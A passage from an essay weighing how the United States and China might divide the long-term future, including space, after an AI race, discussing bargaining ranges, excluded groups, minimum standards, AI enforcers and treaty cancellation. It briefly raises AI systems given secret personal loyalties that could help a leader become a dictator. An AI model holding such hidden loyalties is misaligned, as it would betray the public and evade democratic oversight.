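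A Chinese observer with the opposite preferences would accept any Chinese share above 27 percent when racing carries the 20 percent risk. The two could therefore agree on any American share between 59 and 73 percent. This range narrows as each side's dislike of the other's rule grows. It is about 13 points wide when each side values the other's rule at −20 and 5 points wide at −60. It disappears at −100, where the side that expects to lose the race would gain as much from a catastrophe as the other side would lose.

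These results assume linear values. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that the value of good things may have an upper limit, and the harm from bad things a separate one. The next figures, which leave out the risk of catastrophe, show how much such limits matter.

| How value depends on the size of each share | Racing | 70/30 split | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and harm both grow in proportion | 64 | 64 | 40 |
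| A free region of any size achieves all the good; harm grows in proportion | 64 | 94 | 90 |
| Good grows in proportion; a dictatorship of any size does all the harm | 64 | 50 | 30 |
| Size affects neither | 64 | 80 | 80 |

Someone who mainly wants a free society to survive somewhere should strongly prefer a split. Someone who thinks any permanent dictatorship is an enormous wrong, whatever its size, might prefer to race, because a split guarantees one, while racing gives a 70 percent chance of avoiding it.

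The numbers also don't account for complicity. A government that loses a race to a dictator is a victim, but one that signs a treaty with the dictator and helps enforce it shares responsibility for what the dictator does. People who think it is worse to take part in a wrong than to fail to prevent one could reject a split even if it had the higher expected value.

### People without a seat at the table

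Almost four in five people live outside the United States and China. Two AI powers would not have to ask anyone else before dividing the future, just as Spain and Portugal did not ask the inhabitants of the Americas before drawing their line at Tordesillas. In Plan A, other countries join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth it creates. Astral Codex Ten considers this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

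That is also why bargaining gives these countries so little. If they cannot affect the race, the two powers have no selfish reason to offer them anything. But the powers would lose little by being generous. In Moorhouse's model with even odds, each would accept as few as 100 of the 10,000 units, and Forethought notes that they could spend some of the remaining 9,800 on moral public goods. If they set aside 1,000 units for everyone else and split the rest evenly, each power's utility would fall only from 3.70 to 3.65. If their values were linear, each would lose 10% of its utility.

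Smaller countries have a legal argument. *Star Wars*, an essay from the British think tank Common Wealth, explains that until recently, lawyers read the Outer Space Treaty as banning both national and private appropriation, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it. Supporters of commercial space companies now want a narrower reading. The older reading would give every country a claim to be consulted, but no means of enforcing it.

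Control over chipmaking would give democracies other than the United States more influence. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought suggests that they could take on a larger role in the chip supply chain, or that many countries could build artificial general intelligence together, but warns that such steps might also intensify an arms race.

Citizens of the two powers could lose out too. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given even autocrats some reason to look after them. In Plan A's scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. The public gets a generous dividend, but a government that no longer needed people's work could find it easier to ignore them. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic in these conditions. A leader whose AI systems were personally loyal could negotiate a share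 of the future with a foreign rival and then withhold that share from the public.

Publishing how companies train their AI would make secret loyalties harder to hide. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez asked whether full transparency would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, and Kokotajlo said it would not. He also wants to spread economic power through the dividend and give voters honest AI advisers. These measures might protect a democracy that already works, but they would do less for people whose votes do not count.

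Some of those affected cannot speak for themselves. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from groups that protested, went on strike and argued for their own rights. Chickens cannot do that, and people kill some 200 million of them a day. Companies could design digital minds that never complained about serving others and even enjoyed it, which would make it hard to tell whether they were being wronged. People who do not yet exist cannot object to a treaty that affects whether and how they will live.

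Moorhouse's comparison with the veil of ignorance does not cover these groups, because a government that doesn't know whether it will win still knows that it is not an animal. Forethought proposes reserving a small fraction of all resources for moral views that a small amount could almost fully satisfy, though someone would still have to decide which views qualify.

### Agreeing before anyone is ready

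Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret. A homeowner whose house never burns down may regret paying for insurance, but buying it was still sensible. Someone who gives up a galaxy because they cannot imagine wanting it may later realise that their reasoning was poor from the start. Societies stop children from taking on debt or getting married largely to prevent this second kind of regret.

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

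Governments could make a similar mistake. In the earlier example of Earth and the distant galaxies, power A gave up everything beyond the Solar System and kept 90 of its 100 points of value. If A's people later came to care about distant space as much as power B did, A's share would be worth 25 points to them, while an even split of everything would have been worth 50.

Refusing to negotiate shares would not necessarily give anyone more time to think. If the race continued, the winner could make equally permanent choices, perhaps within months and with nobody able to object. An agreement to slow AI development would provide that time.

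A divided future also reduces the risk of one moral mistake spoiling everything. Suppose the United States has a 20 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship after the AI transition, China has a 90 percent chance of remaining one, and the two chances are independent. If the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning a race between them, a dictatorship has a 41 percent chance of ruling everything. Under a split, the chance that both shares are dictatorships is 18 percent. But the chance of no dictatorship anywhere falls from 59 percent with a race to 8 percent with a split.

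A free region could trade with an unfree one, for example by paying it to treat digital minds better. People could also learn by comparing the two systems. Both would be impossible if a single dictator ruled everything.

Commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* disagree about how long such differences would last. One thinks that leaving large parts of space to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics would lose enormous value, even with basic rules against abuse. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over what everyone should believe, and that agreements to tolerate each other have worked better than most other settlements between religions. This commenter also expects dogmatic settlers to change their minds within a few hundred or a few thousand years. A third doubts that they would, because believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others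 might do the same to prove their loyalty. A divided future would then still contain several ways of life, but each might stop changing.

### Minimum standards and a right to leave

The most direct protection would be a short list of things that nobody could do anywhere. Plan A's space governance supplement says that superintelligent AI might need a lot of thinking to work out exactly what the plan's ban on slavery and torture covers. For instance, someone would have to decide which experiences count as bad, including in minds very unlike human ones.

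Such standards could also make a division more attractive. In the calculation with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the American observer wanted at least 59 percent. If minimum standards made Chinese control neutral instead of harmful, 51 percent would be enough. If they made it worth 20, the observer would accept 39 percent. A ruler who agreed to strict standards might therefore get more space in return. A ban on torturing simulated people would also remove one of the worst threats one power could make against another.

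But outsiders would need a way to enforce the standards inside each share. Forethought proposes putting an AI enforcer on every spacecraft and making it stronger than anyone else in the settlement it accompanies. It would watch large industrial sites, check what computers were doing and stop any spacecraft from leaving without a copy of the enforcer on board. It would need access to the computers because one simulating people in pain might look much like any other from a distance. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcer would apply only a narrow set of rules.

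If every settlement used the same enforcer, one fault could affect them all. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63 percent, though each would cover only a hundredth of the settlements. Using different designs is safer if the damage stays local, but much more dangerous if one rogue settlement could destroy all the others.

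Both governments would find these terms hard to accept. The Chinese government routinely rejects foreign criticism of its human rights record as interference, and a permanent enforcer on its territory would be far more intrusive. The United States might object too if the ban on extreme suffering covered factory farms. A code that banned only what both governments already opposed would be easier to agree on but would protect fewer people.

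A right to leave might require less agreement among the powers about how people should live. Roughly 3 million people left East Germany before 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall because it was losing so many workers. This suggests that emigration can put a lot of pressure on a regime. But a ruler whose economy ran on AI would lose much less when people left, and might not need to improve conditions to keep them.

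The right to leave would also do little for people who did not know about other societies, could not afford the journey, or had no country willing to take them. An AI-run state might raise people never to want to leave. One commenter on Plan A suggests a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define than a rule against slavery or torture.

Emigrants would have more influence if they could take part of their country's resources with them. But each power would then have a reason to lure away the other's citizens, and the agreed shares would keep changing. An autocrat might refuse to sign an agreement that allowed this.

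### Caps, expiry dates and cancellation

Parties can also limit regret by committing less. For private deals, Forethought suggests a cap on how much anyone can promise away, perhaps 10 percent of what they will eventually own. The same cap would preserve much of the benefit of a deal between great powers. If the winner in Moorhouse's model owed the loser only 1,000 of its 10,000 units, and each power were equally likely to win, each would still get 87 percent of the utility it would have gained from an even split, or 63 percent if utility rose with the square root of resources.

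This deal would be much harder to enforce, because the winner would have nine times as much as the loser. In the earlier example of an impartial AI army, no enforcer could protect the weaker side from both its rival and the enforcer once the stronger side had twice the weaker side's force. A cap would also do little about dictatorship, because a dictator who won the race would keep 90 percent of everything.

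A ban on selling shares would keep people from repeating the mistake of Russian voucher holders. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* recommends such a ban for claims in space, comparing it with bans on selling organs or pension rights. Its main concern is lifespan. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if energy determines how long people can live, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. But a ban would also rule out the trades that make a division valuable when people want different things. Two governments that wanted to exchange the Solar System for distant galaxies would have to do so before the ban took effect.

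The post also proposes leaving most of space undivided for now. People would first allocate everything within 1,000 light-years, and later generations would decide who got each more distant shell. Plan A's space supplement similarly suggests distributing 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. A commenter worries that people could copy themselves to win the later rounds. The post's author suggests counting all the copies as one person.

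Dividing space in stages, or by a treaty with an expiry date, would give great powers time to correct mistakes. But a weaker power would lose some of its protection at each new round, and whoever held the inner region could control the launch sites for reaching the rest. An enforcer would have to keep both sides out of the unallocated space, possibly for thousands of years. A dictator with a secure share could wait for the next round without having to become less oppressive.

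Finally, the parties could let a judge cancel the deal. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but rarely for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests broader grounds for cancelling early deals and thinks future AI could help judge them. International law has narrower rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an illegal threat of force, or if it conflicts with a basic norm such as the ban on slavery. A state may sometimes withdraw because circumstances have changed fundamentally, but not from a treaty that establishes a boundary.

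Broad grounds for cancellation would help a winner who wanted to keep everything. In Moorhouse's model, an even split between two powers that are equally likely to win is worth 5,000 guaranteed units to each. If the winner has a one-in-four chance of persuading the judge to cancel the split and then taking all 10,000 units, the deal's value to each power falls to about 1,880 guaranteed units. The powers could tell the judge to consider only what they could have known when they signed. That would make it harder for the winner to escape the deal, but it would also keep the deal in force if it turned out terribly for reasons nobody could have foreseen.
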